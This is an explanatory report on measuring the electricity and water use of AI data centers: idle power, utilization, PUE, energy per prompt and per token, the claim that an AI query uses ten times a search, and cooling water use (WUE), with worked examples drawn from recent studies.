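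Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. During long jobs, the GPUs spent 15% of the time with a program loaded but doing almost nothing, which used 10% of the energy. They spent 61% of the time working, which used 83% of the energy. These shares imply that a loaded but idle GPU drew about half as much power as a working one.

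Estimates of idle power may disagree partly because they are percentages of different baselines. If loaded idle chips drew half as much power as working chips, and the working chips drew 70% of their rated power, then the idle chips drew about 35% of rated power. For conventional servers, Berkeley Lab uses a third baseline, stating idle power as a share of measured maximum power.

Together, these measurements indicate that servers that keep models loaded draw roughly 20% to 35% of their rated power when idle. The lab's high case of 30% may be closer to practice than its main assumption of 20%, and none of the measurements supports 50%. Whole-server readings from a commercial inference service would settle the question, but companies have not published any that Smith and colleagues could use.

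### How busy inference servers are

Berkeley Lab has also lowered its assumption about inference utilization. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* assumed 40%. Several industry experts then told the lab that this was much too high, because companies must install enough servers for the busiest hours and underuse many of them the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues now assume that inference servers are about as busy as conventional servers in companies' own data centers, with utilization reaching 20% in 2030, or 30% in a high case. In the worked example, cutting utilization from 40% to 20% lowers average power from 4.0 to 3.0 kW. The lab still has no measured data to confirm either figure, and raising both inference inputs to 30% adds a fifth to its national total for 2030.

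The university data fit the lower assumption better. In jobs that served live requests, Lei and colleagues found that the GPUs sat idle for 61% of the time that a program was loaded, and used 48% of their energy in that state. The remaining 39% is close to the old 40%, but the average computing level must have been lower, because they counted a chip as active if any of its computing or memory signals rose above 5%.

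Utilization also varies a lot between services. Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns from commercial services on their own GPUs, and the share of time the GPUs were idle ranged from 14% for a chatbot to 76% for a coding service, whose short requests left long gaps. Vadari monitored 14 GPUs for 18 days that kept models ready but were almost never used, and their average utilization was 0.11%.

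Even an accurate utilization figure isn't enough to determine electricity use. In another experiment, Lei and colleagues sent requests to a few GPUs in a group of eight instead of spreading them evenly. The group's energy use fell by 44% while its average utilization hardly changed, because the spare GPUs could drop to a low-power idle state. But the 95th-percentile response time rose by 80% to 93%, so operators who promise fast responses are unlikely to use this method.

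### From servers to the building

With an average power for each type of machine, the rest is multiplication:

annual IT electricity = sum over all equipment types of (number of machines × average power × 8,760 hours)

annual site electricity = annual IT electricity × PUE

Storage and network switches need to be counted separately from servers. Berkeley Lab counts the fast links between GPUs inside a server as part of the server, so an analyst using its method should not add them again.

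AI facilities use relatively little electricity beyond what their IT equipment draws. Smith and colleagues model an average PUE of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all US data centers. Hyperscale and colocation sites together averaged under 1.4 in 2023, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*.

Part of the advantage of hyperscale and AI facilities comes from more efficient backup power. Electricity usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system that bridges outages, and some of it is lost as heat. The report assumes that the UPS passes on 77% to 85% of the electricity in server closets and other small rooms, 80% to 94% in colocation and midsize sites, and 90% to 99% in hyperscale and AI facilities. If all IT electricity passes through a UPS that is 80% efficient, the PUE is at least 1.25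 (1 ÷ 0.80) before counting cooling. A UPS that is 97% efficient adds only about 0.03. Hyperscale and AI operators also allow a wider range of room temperatures, and liquid-cooled servers tolerate warmer water, so their chillers run for fewer hours.

These PUE figures come from simulations. The lab combined nine cooling systems with several types of data center, varied the operating conditions, and simulated each version using weather data from 965 stations. The simulations assume that equipment runs as designed, which the lab admits is rare. For example, some air conditioners in a room may add moisture to the air while others remove it. The lab checked the results against PUEs that companies report and adjusted them, but a new AI building's PUE could still differ considerably from 1.145. A low PUE also doesn't show that a building is used for AI. Newkirk and colleagues cite an average of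 1.1 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported for its facilities in 2023, and those also handle search, video and ordinary cloud work.

A low PUE does not mean low total electricity use. For example, a building with 5,000 of the 10 kW training servers, averaging 6.0 kW each, uses far more electricity at a PUE of 1.145 than a building with 5,000 two-processor servers, averaging 335 W each, uses at a PUE of 1.45.

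| | AI training building | Conventional building |
|---|---|---|
| Average IT power | 30 MW | 1.7 MW |
| Average overhead | 4.4 MW | 0.8 MW |
| Average total power | 34.4 MW | 2.4 MW |
| Electricity per year | 301 GWh | 21 GWh |

The AI building uses 14 times as much electricity as the conventional building, and its overhead alone uses more than that building's total. This comparison doesn't account for how much computing each building does.

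PUE also depends on where the meter sits. An eight-GPU Nvidia server contains 12 fan modules, and a rack meter counts the electricity they use as IT load, even though they do cooling. Suppose a hall has an IT load of 100 kW, including 10 kW for server fans, and 14.5 kW of overhead, for a PUE of 1.145. If the operator replaces the fans with liquid cooling whose pumps use 3 kW outside the servers, the total falls from 114.5 to 107.5 kW, but the PUE rises to 1.19 (107.5 ÷ 90).

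### Size and rack density

Conventional data centers vary widely in size. In Berkeley Lab's classification, the smallest types average under 150 square feet, a company's own data center about 2,700, and a single hyperscale hall about 30,000. AI training has pushed the upper end much higher. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), which argues for designing AI data centers and power grids together, reports that AI campuses now concentrate hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts behind a single substation. A conventional hyperscale campus can also reach hundreds of megawatts, so power demand alone doesn't prove that a site is for AI.

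Power per rack differs more clearly between AI and conventional data centers. A rack with five of Brookhaven's servers has a rated power of 51 kW and a measured peak of about 42 kW, roughly ten times the 4 to 5 kW of a typical rack. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage for AI sites, puts the newest AI racks at over 100 kW. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

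Planners who estimate a data center's electricity demand from its floor area, as they might for an office or warehouse, could be wrong by a factor of 20 because power per rack varies so much. An IT load of 30 MW fills almost 6,700 racks at 4.5 kW per rack, but only 300 at 100 kW. Replacing ordinary racks with AI racks in an old building could raise its demand by a similar factor, although the power and cooling equipment would usually need replacing too.

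### Load swings

A conventional data center runs many unrelated jobs, whose peaks and troughs in power use largely cancel out. Grid engineers often treat its load as relatively steady, according to *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026). In a large training run, by contrast, thousands of GPUs each compute part of a model and then wait to exchange results, so their power use falls and rises together. Power use also drops when the system saves its progress or loads new data.

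Newkirk and colleagues saw this pattern in language model training, where the power draw of all eight servers dropped at the same moments. Training an image classifier on the same type of server drew nearly constant power, as do the scientific simulations that conventional supercomputers run. Large swings therefore depend on the type of model as well as on the use of accelerators.

Newkirk and colleagues estimate from these records that the power draw of a cluster of 80,000 GPUs would swing by about 24 MW within 20 milliseconds. That is about a quarter of the cluster's rated power of 102 MW (10,000 servers at 10.2 kW each). Their most frequent readings were about two seconds apart, so their estimate of the swing's size has better support than their estimate of its speed. The IEA gives a larger swing of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second, perhaps partly because its figure covers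 a longer interval and includes the use of models as well as training. *From Barrier to Bridge* gives ramps of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second for the largest clusters.

In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds. The event is often cited in writing on this subject, and *From Barrier to Bridge* mentions it in discussing AI load ramps. But *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, attributes the loss to a transmission line fault, after which protective equipment at the data centers disconnected them. Conventional data centers have such equipment too, so the event is evidence about large clusters of data centers in general and is weak evidence about AI training.

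Swings in power draw hardly affect annual electricity use, because the dips and peaks average out, but they do affect the peak demand a utility has to plan for. A site that moves between 40 and 80 MW many times a minute can look like a steady 60 MW on an ordinary billing meter. The operator's batteries may smooth out some of the swings, so that even a faster meter would not record them all.

### Common errors

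The most common mistake is to treat rated power as average power. For the 10 kW server, this overstates electricity use by 67% for training and by more than a factor of three for inference. An annual figure equal to rated power multiplied by 8,760 hours shows that this mistake was made.

Counting only the GPUs underestimates a server's power use. Eight H100s at 700 W each draw 5.6 kW, but the whole server drew about 7.9 kW under the language model workload at Brookhaven. A calculation has this error if it multiplies the number of GPUs by the wattage per chip and adds nothing for the rest of the server.

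Other estimates treat capacity as use. A planner at a Virginia utility told Newkirk and colleagues that his or her biggest headache was not knowing how much electricity AI sites would actually consume. When a developer claims 100 MW of IT load, the planner asked, "how much demand is that really?" The worked example allows a rough answer for a building that the operator has filled with servers up to 100 MW of rated power:

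| Assumption | Average site power at a PUE of 1.145 | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power all year (the error) | 114.5 MW | 1,003 GWh |
| All servers do training | 68.7 MW | 602 GWh |
| All servers do inference, at the lab's main assumptions | 34.4 MW | 301 GWh |

An operator who plans by measured peak power, as Latif and colleagues suggest, could fit about 20% more servers into the same 100 MW, which would raise the training case to 82 MW. The estimates would be lower if the 100 MW includes halls that the owner will not fill for years. A grid connection also usually exceeds the IT load, and operators leave much of it unused.

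An analyst can check whether capacity has been mistaken for consumption by dividing the annual electricity by the capacity multiplied by 8,760 hours. A result near 100% means that capacity was probably used as consumption. The IEA's data file *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) gives load factors by region, along with installed capacity and PUE, so an analyst can compare a claim with regional averages.

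Confusing a data center's IT load with the site's total load causes an error of about 15% for AI buildings and 45% at the average US power usage effectiveness (PUE). The error can be an underestimate or an overestimate. For example, some analysts overestimate the total by applying a PUE to the size of a grid connection, which already covers cooling and losses.

Projecting from old growth rates can also cause errors. In a 2016 report, Berkeley Lab assumed that the power of the largest conventional servers would keep growing by 7% a year, as it had before 2007, so it projected 20 kW per server in 2020. The lab later found that no servers that powerful had reached the market and halved the figure to 10 kW. Comparing the assumed wattage with the specification sheets of servers on sale takes a few minutes and would have caught this error.

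## Measuring energy per unit of computing

In the earlier comparison, the AI building used 14 times as much electricity as the conventional one. To compare their efficiency, an analyst would have to divide each building's electricity by its output, but the outputs have no common unit. The conventional building may answer web requests, process card payments and store files, while the AI building may do trillions of calculations to train a model or generate text for a chatbot. Counting requests doesn't measure storage either, since a drive uses electricity all year whether or not anyone opens the files on it.

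Engineers can still compare machines or services that do the same kind of work. For AI, they mostly use calculations per joule, energy per token and energy per request. A joule is the energy used by drawing one watt for one second, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour (Wh).

### Calculations per joule

Chip makers publish each chip's maximum number of calculations per second. Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers at a rated power of 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion calculations per joule. Chips running real services do far fewer per joule. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) assumes that each H100 accounts for up to 1,500 watts, including the rest of the server and the building's overhead. It also assumes that chips answering chatbot requests run at about 10% of their top speed and use 70% of peak power on average. At those rates, each H100 does 98.9 trillion calculations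 a second using 1,050 watts, or 94 billion per joule, a fifteenth of the figure calculated from the chip's specifications.

Calculations per joule is a good measure for comparing AI chips, and the IEA estimates that leading chips improve on it by roughly 30% to 40% a year. But it is a poor guide to the efficiency of a service. An H100 does twice as many calculations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an operator can raise the ratio just by storing the model's numbers less precisely. A small model may also need only a tenth of the calculations a large one needs to answer the same question, a saving the ratio would not show. The ratio is even less useful for conventional servers, because tasks such as looking up a bank balance take hardly any arithmetic of this kind.

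### Energy per token

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word each. The energy per token depends on the size of the model, measured in parameters, the numbers that the model learns in training. Epoch AI worked through an example for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, assuming that it uses 100 billion parameters for each token:

| Step | Working | Result |
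|---|---|---|
| Calculations per token | 2 × 100 billion parameters | 200 billion |
| Calculations per answer | 200 billion × 500 tokens | 100 trillion |
| Time on one H100 | 100 trillion ÷ 98.9 trillion a second | about 1 second |
| Energy per answer | 1 second × 1,050 watts | 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh |

Dividing by 500 tokens gives 2.1 joules per token. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so Epoch AI had to guess the inputs and deliberately guessed high. For instance, it assumed 500 tokens per answer, but answers in one large collection of chatbot conversations averaged a little over half that.

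Energy per token doesn't account for how many tokens a task takes, and reasoning models write out long working before they answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models, and found that the reasoning versions produced more than 10,000 tokens per practice answer in training. At 2.1 joules per token, a 10,000-token answer would use 5.8 Wh, 20 times as much as the 500-token answer.

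Energy use also depends on the length of the input. Epoch AI estimates that a prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a short academic paper, would use around 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens, about 200 pages, would use almost 40 Wh. In these estimates, ten times as much text takes about 16 times as much energy, though better software could reduce this. The model processes a document once, so later questions in the same conversation use much less energy.

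### How Google measured a prompt

Energy per request includes the length of the task, and it is the figure that companies quote most. The most detailed account comes from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, who had access to Google's own power readings. They first listed every model that serves the Gemini app, including the small ones that sort and route prompts, and matched each model to the machines running it. Then they recorded the power those machines drew and the time that Google allocated them to each model, and divided the total by the number of prompts:

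energy per prompt = sum of (machine power × time allocated × PUE) ÷ number of prompts

For the median text prompt in May 2025, the result was 0.24 Wh:

| Component | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators while working | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

Counting only the accelerators would give 0.14 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure the way many benchmark studies do, counting only accelerators in the tenth of data centers that used the least energy per prompt, and got 0.10 Wh. Google could therefore have accurately published 0.10, 0.14 or 0.24 Wh for the same service in the same month.

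Even the widest figure omits the user's device, the internet connection, data storage and model training. Training's share can be large, and it depends on how many people use the model. Epoch AI reports that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 MW for about three months, or roughly 49 GWh. If ChatGPT's billion messages a day over the following nine months all went to that model, the final training run would add about 0.18 Wh to each message (49 GWh ÷ 270 billion). Total development energy could be several times higher than that of the final run, since experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 project.

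Elsworth and colleagues calculated their median from model averages rather than individual prompts. They ordered the models by average energy use per prompt and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They chose this method because a small number of long prompts and little-used models consume a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a mean. The method is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts does not give the total energy use. Suppose that 90 of every 100 prompts go to a model that uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and 10 go to a model that uses 10 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the 100 prompts use 121.6 Wh, an average of about 1.2 Wh each.

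### Other estimates, reasoning and agents

Several estimates for ordinary text prompts are close to Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query in June 2025, but did not explain what the figure covered. The Microsoft Research study *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* puts the median for large models at 0.31 Wh, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Epoch AI's estimate is 0.3 Wh. Of the four figures, only Google's has both a published method and measurements from a working service.

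Benchmark results for open models vary much more. Elsworth and colleagues compared two tests of the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One implied about 1.7 Wh per prompt (580 prompts per kilowatt-hour) and the other about 0.28 Wh (3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour). One likely cause is a difference in batching, in which a chip works on many users' requests at once. Some benchmarks send one request at a time, which makes results easy to compare but leaves much of the chip unused. According to the Microsoft study, prominent estimates that don't reflect the conditions of large commercial services overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times.

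Ostrovsky's July 2026 figure for answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot is about 0.6 Wh, twice Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Ostrovsky's figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the difference isn't evidence that answering a message now takes more energy.

The IEA's 2026 estimates cover heavier tasks. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) quotes about 1.1 Wh for a standard request to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps by itself, and about 50 Wh for an agent that also reasons at length. As Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, points out, these numbers cover only the GPUs. Google's components imply multiplying accelerator energy by 1.7 to reach the whole facility (0.24 ÷ 0.14), and Morrison and colleagues use 2.1 for their own cluster. The table applies both factors:

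| Task | GPUs only (Wh) | Whole facility (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer, medium model | 0.05 | about 0.1 |
| Text answer, large model | 0.31 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Agent without reasoning | 1.1 | 1.9–2.3 |
| Single answer with reasoning | 7.6 | 13–16 |
| Agent with reasoning | 50 | 85–105 |

The medium model in the first row and the reasoning model in the fourth are the same model, without reasoning in the first row and with it in the fourth, so reasoning alone raised its energy use about 150-fold. An agent calls the model four to six times, which explains most of the further rise to 50 Wh.

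These figures are rough. The IEA took its text figures from a benchmark that sends one request at a time, so commercial services probably use less energy per request. It estimated the agent figures by scaling up from that benchmark rather than measuring an agent. But no plausible correction would close the gap between 0.1 Wh and 100 Wh, so a company that quotes energy per request should also specify the type of request.

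### The claim that an AI query uses ten times as much as a search

The search figure in this comparison dates from January 2009. Google (2009) was responding to a claim that a typical search produced 7 grams of carbon dioxide, and put the figure at 0.2 grams and 0.0003 kWh, or 0.3 Wh. Google counted the servers that handle a query and earlier work such as building the search index. Willison (2009), in *Leo Hickman on the carbon cost of Googling*, noted that the two estimates had different boundaries. The critic appeared to have divided Google's total emissions, including spare capacity, by the number of searches. Google's study of Gemini prompts also includes spare machines, so the company's figures for a search and a prompt have different boundaries.

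The tenfold ratio between AI requests and searches first appeared as an estimate of monetary cost. In early 2023 John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters in an interview that the Daily Times reprinted that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Applied to energy, ten times the 0.3 Wh figure for a search is 3 Wh. Later that year de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, and put their electricity use at 564 MWh a day. EPRI later gave 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request, which it also described as about ten times a search. At 2.9 Wh each, 564 MWh would cover about 195 million requests a day.

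The 564 MWh a day is an average of 6.5 kW per server, which is close to that type of server's maximum power. The estimate therefore has the rated-power error described in the previous section. It also assumes 4,000 tokens in and 2,000 out per query, far more text than most people exchange with a chatbot. Epoch AI's own estimate is ten times lower, which it attributes mainly to this difference in text length, along with newer chips and a smaller model.

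The newer figures for a simple prompt, 0.24 to 0.34 Wh, are about the same as Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh for a search. Search may have become more efficient since then, so a prompt and a search don't necessarily use equal energy now. Vanderbauwhede's *Emissions from ChatGPT are much higher than from conventional search (updated)* calls the 2009 figure entirely outdated, because servers' energy intensity has since fallen by a factor of four, the number of servers per workload by a factor of five, and PUE by 25%. If all three reductions applied to Google search, a search would now use about 0.011 Wh (0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 5 × 0.75), and a Gemini prompt would use about 21 times as much.

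That is probably too high, because Google was already unusually efficient in 2009 and a search now takes more computing, sometimes including an AI summary. A simple prompt could use anywhere from about 1 to about 20 times as much energy as a search. Ten is within that range, but confirming it would require a current measurement of a search. An agent that reasons at length uses far more than ten times as much energy as a search, even by the 2009 figure.

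The change in energy per AI query makes a large difference to totals. In Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, de Vries said that Google's search engine would need as much power as Ireland if all nine billion daily searches became chatbot exchanges. The IEA now estimates that replacing all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centers' electricity use.

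### Why totals rise while energy per task falls

Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Using the median may exaggerate the drop, because the figure changes abruptly when the median prompt shifts from a large model to a smaller one. For AI tasks in general, the IEA estimates that energy use per task falls at least tenfold each year. Chips contribute a gain of only 30% to 40% a year, so most of the improvement must come from software and smaller models.

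Better software doesn't make a server draw much less power, because the server still draws power when idle. The 10 kW inference server from the previous section draws 7 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle, so it averages 3.0 kW when it is busy 20% of the time. If an update halves the computing that each prompt needs and the number of prompts stays the same, the server is busy 10% of the time and averages 2.5 kW (7 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9), a saving of only 17%. If users send twice as many prompts, the average returns to 3.0 kW, so energy per prompt has halved but the site's electricity use has not changed. The total falls substantially only if the operator switches servers off or buys fewer of them, and AI companies have been buying more.

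Demand for AI computing has grown partly because AI has more users and partly because each user asks for more. The IEA reports that major model providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. Suppose a service answers a million simple prompts a day at 3 Wh each, or 3 MWh in total. A year later, a simple prompt takes 0.3 Wh and the service answers three million a day, using 0.9 MWh. If users also run 36,000 agent tasks a day at 100 Wh each, these add 3.6 MWh, for a total of 4.5 MWh. Energy per simple prompt has fallen tenfold, but the service's electricity use has risen by 50%, the same rise that the IEA found for AI-focused data centers in 2025. Agent tasks make up just 1.2% of requests, so the median request still uses 0.3 Wh.

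Estimating total energy use from the number of prompts fails for the same reason. Ritchie multiplies 10 billion text queries a day, about four times ChatGPT's reported traffic, by a generous 1 Wh each and gets 3.65 TWh a year. That is only about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Training one large model adds little, since xAI's Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh. Ritchie suspects that much of the rest goes to AI inside other products, such as search summaries, advertising, content moderation and business software, but companies don't publish the breakdown.

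Dividing the total by the number of prompts is equally misleading. Spreading the 155 TWh over the same 10 billion daily queries would give 42 Wh per query, about 180 times Google's measured median. A utility planning for a new AI campus needs the site's expected load in megawatts, which energy per prompt alone does not provide.

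## Measuring water use on site and at power plants

A data center's average load in megawatts also determines how much heat it must remove. Some sites evaporate water to remove heat and others use almost none, and water use per kilowatt-hour differs more than tenfold between companies. The power plants that supply a data center usually consume more water than the site does, often far away, so an analyst needs separate estimates for the site and its electricity supply.

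### Taking heat off the chip and releasing it outdoors

To cool a data center, air or liquid first carries heat from the chips out of the racks, and equipment outside the building then releases it, nearly always into the air. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes this process at a typical large air-cooled site. Fans blow cool air through the servers, and the warmed air passes over coils carrying cold water. That water carries the heat to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that transfers it to a second stream of water. The second stream flows to an outdoor cooling tower, where part of it evaporates as it falls through moving air. The rest, now cooler, returns to the chiller.

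A newer design for AI racks needs no chiller for most of the year. The liquid that cools the chips releases its heat directly through outdoor dry coolers, which work like radiators.

The first stage consumes little water in either design. The main exception is a site that cools its incoming air by spraying water into it (adiabatic cooling). Many halls, including some with liquid-cooled racks, also add moisture to the air to prevent static electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, reports that this can take millions of gallons a year at a large site.

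The second stage largely determines the total. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat, so removing 1 kWh by evaporation alone takes roughly 1.5 liters. At a PUE of 1.1, each kilowatt-hour of IT electricity produces 1.1 kWh of heat, and removing all of it by evaporation would consume about 1.6 liters, which is a useful ceiling for checking claims about WUE. Many sites fall between zero and this ceiling because they run dry coolers most of the time and spray water on them in hot weather. Han and colleagues report that the spray typically runs for 5% to 15% of the year, and up to 40% in hotter climates.

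### Why "closed loop" does not mean "no water"

Developers often use "closed loop" for the recirculating liquid that cools the chips. Neither this term nor "liquid-cooled" specifies how the heat leaves the building. For example, Meta describes the cooling at its campus in Lebanon, Indiana, as a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that recirculates the same water. Yet the company has secured 8 million gallons per day (MGD) of water capacity because it will evaporate water outdoors on the hottest days. It has also secured 4 MGD of wastewater capacity.

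Outdoor cooling equipment can consume water even if it has a closed loop. In a closed-circuit cooling tower, the liquid that carries the heat stays inside pipes while a separate spray of water evaporates on the outside.

Even a fully closed system needs water for its initial fill and for occasional flushing and refilling. Masanet estimates that filling one chilled-water loop for a site with 100 MW of IT capacity takes about 0.5 to 1.5 million liters, or what three to eight average US homes use indoors in a year. A 100 MW site that relies on evaporation could use that much in half a day. WUE does not count the initial fill.

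### What operators report

Han and colleagues calculated US figures for 12 large operators from the operators' 2024 sustainability reports. The five hyperscale companies account for about 86% of US hyperscale IT load, while the seven colocation companies account for only about 22% of the colocation load.

| US data centers, 2024 | Lowest WUE | Average, weighted by IT electricity | Highest WUE |
|---|---|---|---|
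| Five hyperscale operators | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Seven colocation operators | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 |

A WUE of 1.36 would mean that evaporation removed more than four-fifths of an operator's heat, and a WUE of 0.10 would mean that it removed about 6%. Each figure is an average for all of an operator's US data centers, so individual sites vary even more, and it covers AI and conventional servers together.

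Some of these figures rest on assumptions. The operator at 0.10 had reported withdrawals of 0.13, and Han and colleagues assumed that it consumed 75% of the water it withdrew. For the operator at 1.36, they assigned 68% of its worldwide water use to the United States based on electricity use, and used another company's PUE. For the colocation operator with the lowest figure, they used its worldwide totals and again assumed 75% consumption. These adjustments could change a company's place in the ranking, but they are too small to explain a 14-fold range.

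The most recent comparison is the 2026 review on Koomey's website, *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which covers the world's 20 largest operators. Thirteen publish both a PUE and a WUE, and the other seven publish no WUE. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the lowest WUE, followed by Meta, which has the best combination of the two ratios. The review attributes low values partly to companies designing both their servers and their buildings, which lets them choose servers that tolerate warm air. A colocation company has to cool whatever its tenants install. AWS paid for the research, but the researchers kept editorial control.

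### Withdrawal, consumption and reclaimed water

Some of the WUEs in the review's chart are based on water withdrawal, some on consumption, and some on an unknown basis, so a company's position in the chart depends partly on which basis it chose.

The standards allow this confusion. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* defines WUE with "annual site water usage" as the numerator, which could mean water withdrawn or water consumed. The Green Grid's original definition includes the water that operators drain from cooling towers, so it is closer to withdrawal. The international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-9, has three categories. Category 1 counts all the water that enters the site. Category 2 subtracts water that the site passes on for non-industrial reuse, and Category 3 adds the water consumed to generate the site's electricity. Masanet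 found that none of the 31 water studies he reviewed gave the category of the WUEs they used.

An analyst cannot convert withdrawal to consumption with a fixed ratio, because the share consumed depends on how much water the cooling tower drains. As tower water evaporates, minerals build up in what remains, so operators regularly drain some of it and add fresh water. A tower that evaporates 3 liters for every liter it drains withdraws 4 liters and consumes 75% of them. If better water treatment lets the operator drain only half a liter, withdrawal falls to 3.5 liters and the share consumed rises to 86%, while evaporation stays the same. Han and colleagues put the usual share at 70% to 90%.

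Neither the Green Grid's WUE nor the main international version separates drinking water from reclaimed water, which is mostly municipal wastewater that a treatment plant has cleaned enough for industrial use. Suppose a site with an average IT load of 100 MW takes in 876 million liters a year, half reclaimed water and half drinking water, and evaporates three-quarters of the total. Its WUE is 1.0 by withdrawal and 0.75 by consumption, but it takes in only 0.5 liters of drinking water per kilowatt-hour.

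In *An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater*, Koomey and Schmidt (2026) looked for sites worldwide that the ten largest operators cool with reclaimed water. As of December 2025, they had confirmed 24 at Amazon, which funded the study. Two other companies had 17 and 13, three had between six and eight each, and the rest had one or none. The counts include only sites with public evidence, so the true numbers are probably higher.

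Where figures exist, drinking water still makes up most of the water that data centers withdraw. It accounted for 94% of one hyperscale operator's US withdrawals, according to the operator's site data. For two colocation companies with large businesses abroad, Han and colleagues found worldwide shares of 58% and 63%. Using reclaimed water reduces demand on the drinking water system, but cooling towers still evaporate it, which reduces the flow of any river that used to receive that treated wastewater.

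### Whether AI facilities use more water per kilowatt-hour

The argument that AI facilities use less water depends on the temperature of their cooling liquid. A dry cooler can cool a liquid only to within a few degrees of the outdoor air, and engineers commonly assume a 5°C gap. If a hall needs its cooling liquid at 25°C, dry coolers can supply it without evaporative cooling only when it is 20°C or colder outside. Some new AI servers accept liquid at 45°C, so their dry coolers could work in outdoor temperatures up to 40°C, which few places exceed for long.

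Manufacturers and operators are starting to use this advantage. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (Gaster, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, cites Nvidia's Rubin generation of AI systems as an example. Nvidia says these systems can run on 45°C liquid with dry coolers and consume close to no water, even in warm climates. Microsoft has introduced an AI data center design that consumes no water for cooling after the initial fill.

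The developer of a planned AI campus in Wisconsin had to disclose the site's expected water use. Only the non-AI servers would need cooling water, for no more than about 480 hours a year. The site is expected to use an average of about 23,000 gallons a day, including water for staff, which is not much more than the 18,000 a large US office building uses. Its use on the hottest days would be far higher, which matters for the town's pipes.

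On the other hand, evaporative cooling saves electricity that an operator with a limited grid connection can use for computing, which is a strong reason to choose cooling towers where water is available. Air also still cools about 20% or more of the load in liquid-cooled AI racks, according to Han and colleagues, and that part of the load cannot use 45°C liquid.

Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that the average WUE for all US data centers stayed just over 0.36 through 2023, and projects that it will reach 0.45 to 0.48 by 2028. The lab attributes the rise to higher WUEs at hyperscale and colocation sites and to the water that liquid-cooled systems consume. The report still has the latest official US estimate of data center water use, because Smith and colleagues updated the electricity figures in June 2026 but not the water figures.

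The lab's WUE projection depends on what it assumed about the second stage of cooling. It modeled liquid-cooled AI sites with dry coolers and with evaporative cooling towers, and treated the towers as the base case. Only the towers consume much water, so the projected WUE will be too high if more operators choose dry coolers than the lab expected in 2024.

The lab also seems to have used an unusual denominator for its average, total electricity, although its report defines WUE per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. The report estimates that data centers consumed 66 billion liters on site in 2023. Dividing this by their total electricity use of 176 billion kWh gives 0.375 liters per kWh, close to the stated average. Dividing it by IT electricity alone, about 126 billion kWh at the lab's average PUE of 1.4, gives 0.52. Han and colleagues multiplied the lab's average by IT electricity and got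 54 to 63 billion liters for 2024, less than the lab's figure for 2023, even though electricity use had grown.

This affects the comparison over time. If the 2028 figures have the same denominator, they convert to 0.52 to 0.65 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, using the lab's projected PUEs of 1.15 and 1.35. At the low end, WUE would be unchanged since 2023, and the apparent increase would come from falling overhead. The converted 2023 value of 0.52 is close to the 0.53 that Han and colleagues estimated for 2024 from company reports.

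Masanet found that other researchers' national average WUEs for 2030 ranged from 0.22, in a study that expected a large shift to advanced liquid cooling, to 2.5, in work that assumed mostly air-cooled racks and evaporative towers. The higher figure comes with a PUE of 1.75, at which the ceiling is about 2.6 liters. To average 2.5, almost every data center in the country would have to remove nearly all of its heat by evaporating water. That is implausible when some of the largest operators already report WUEs of 0.10 to 0.38.

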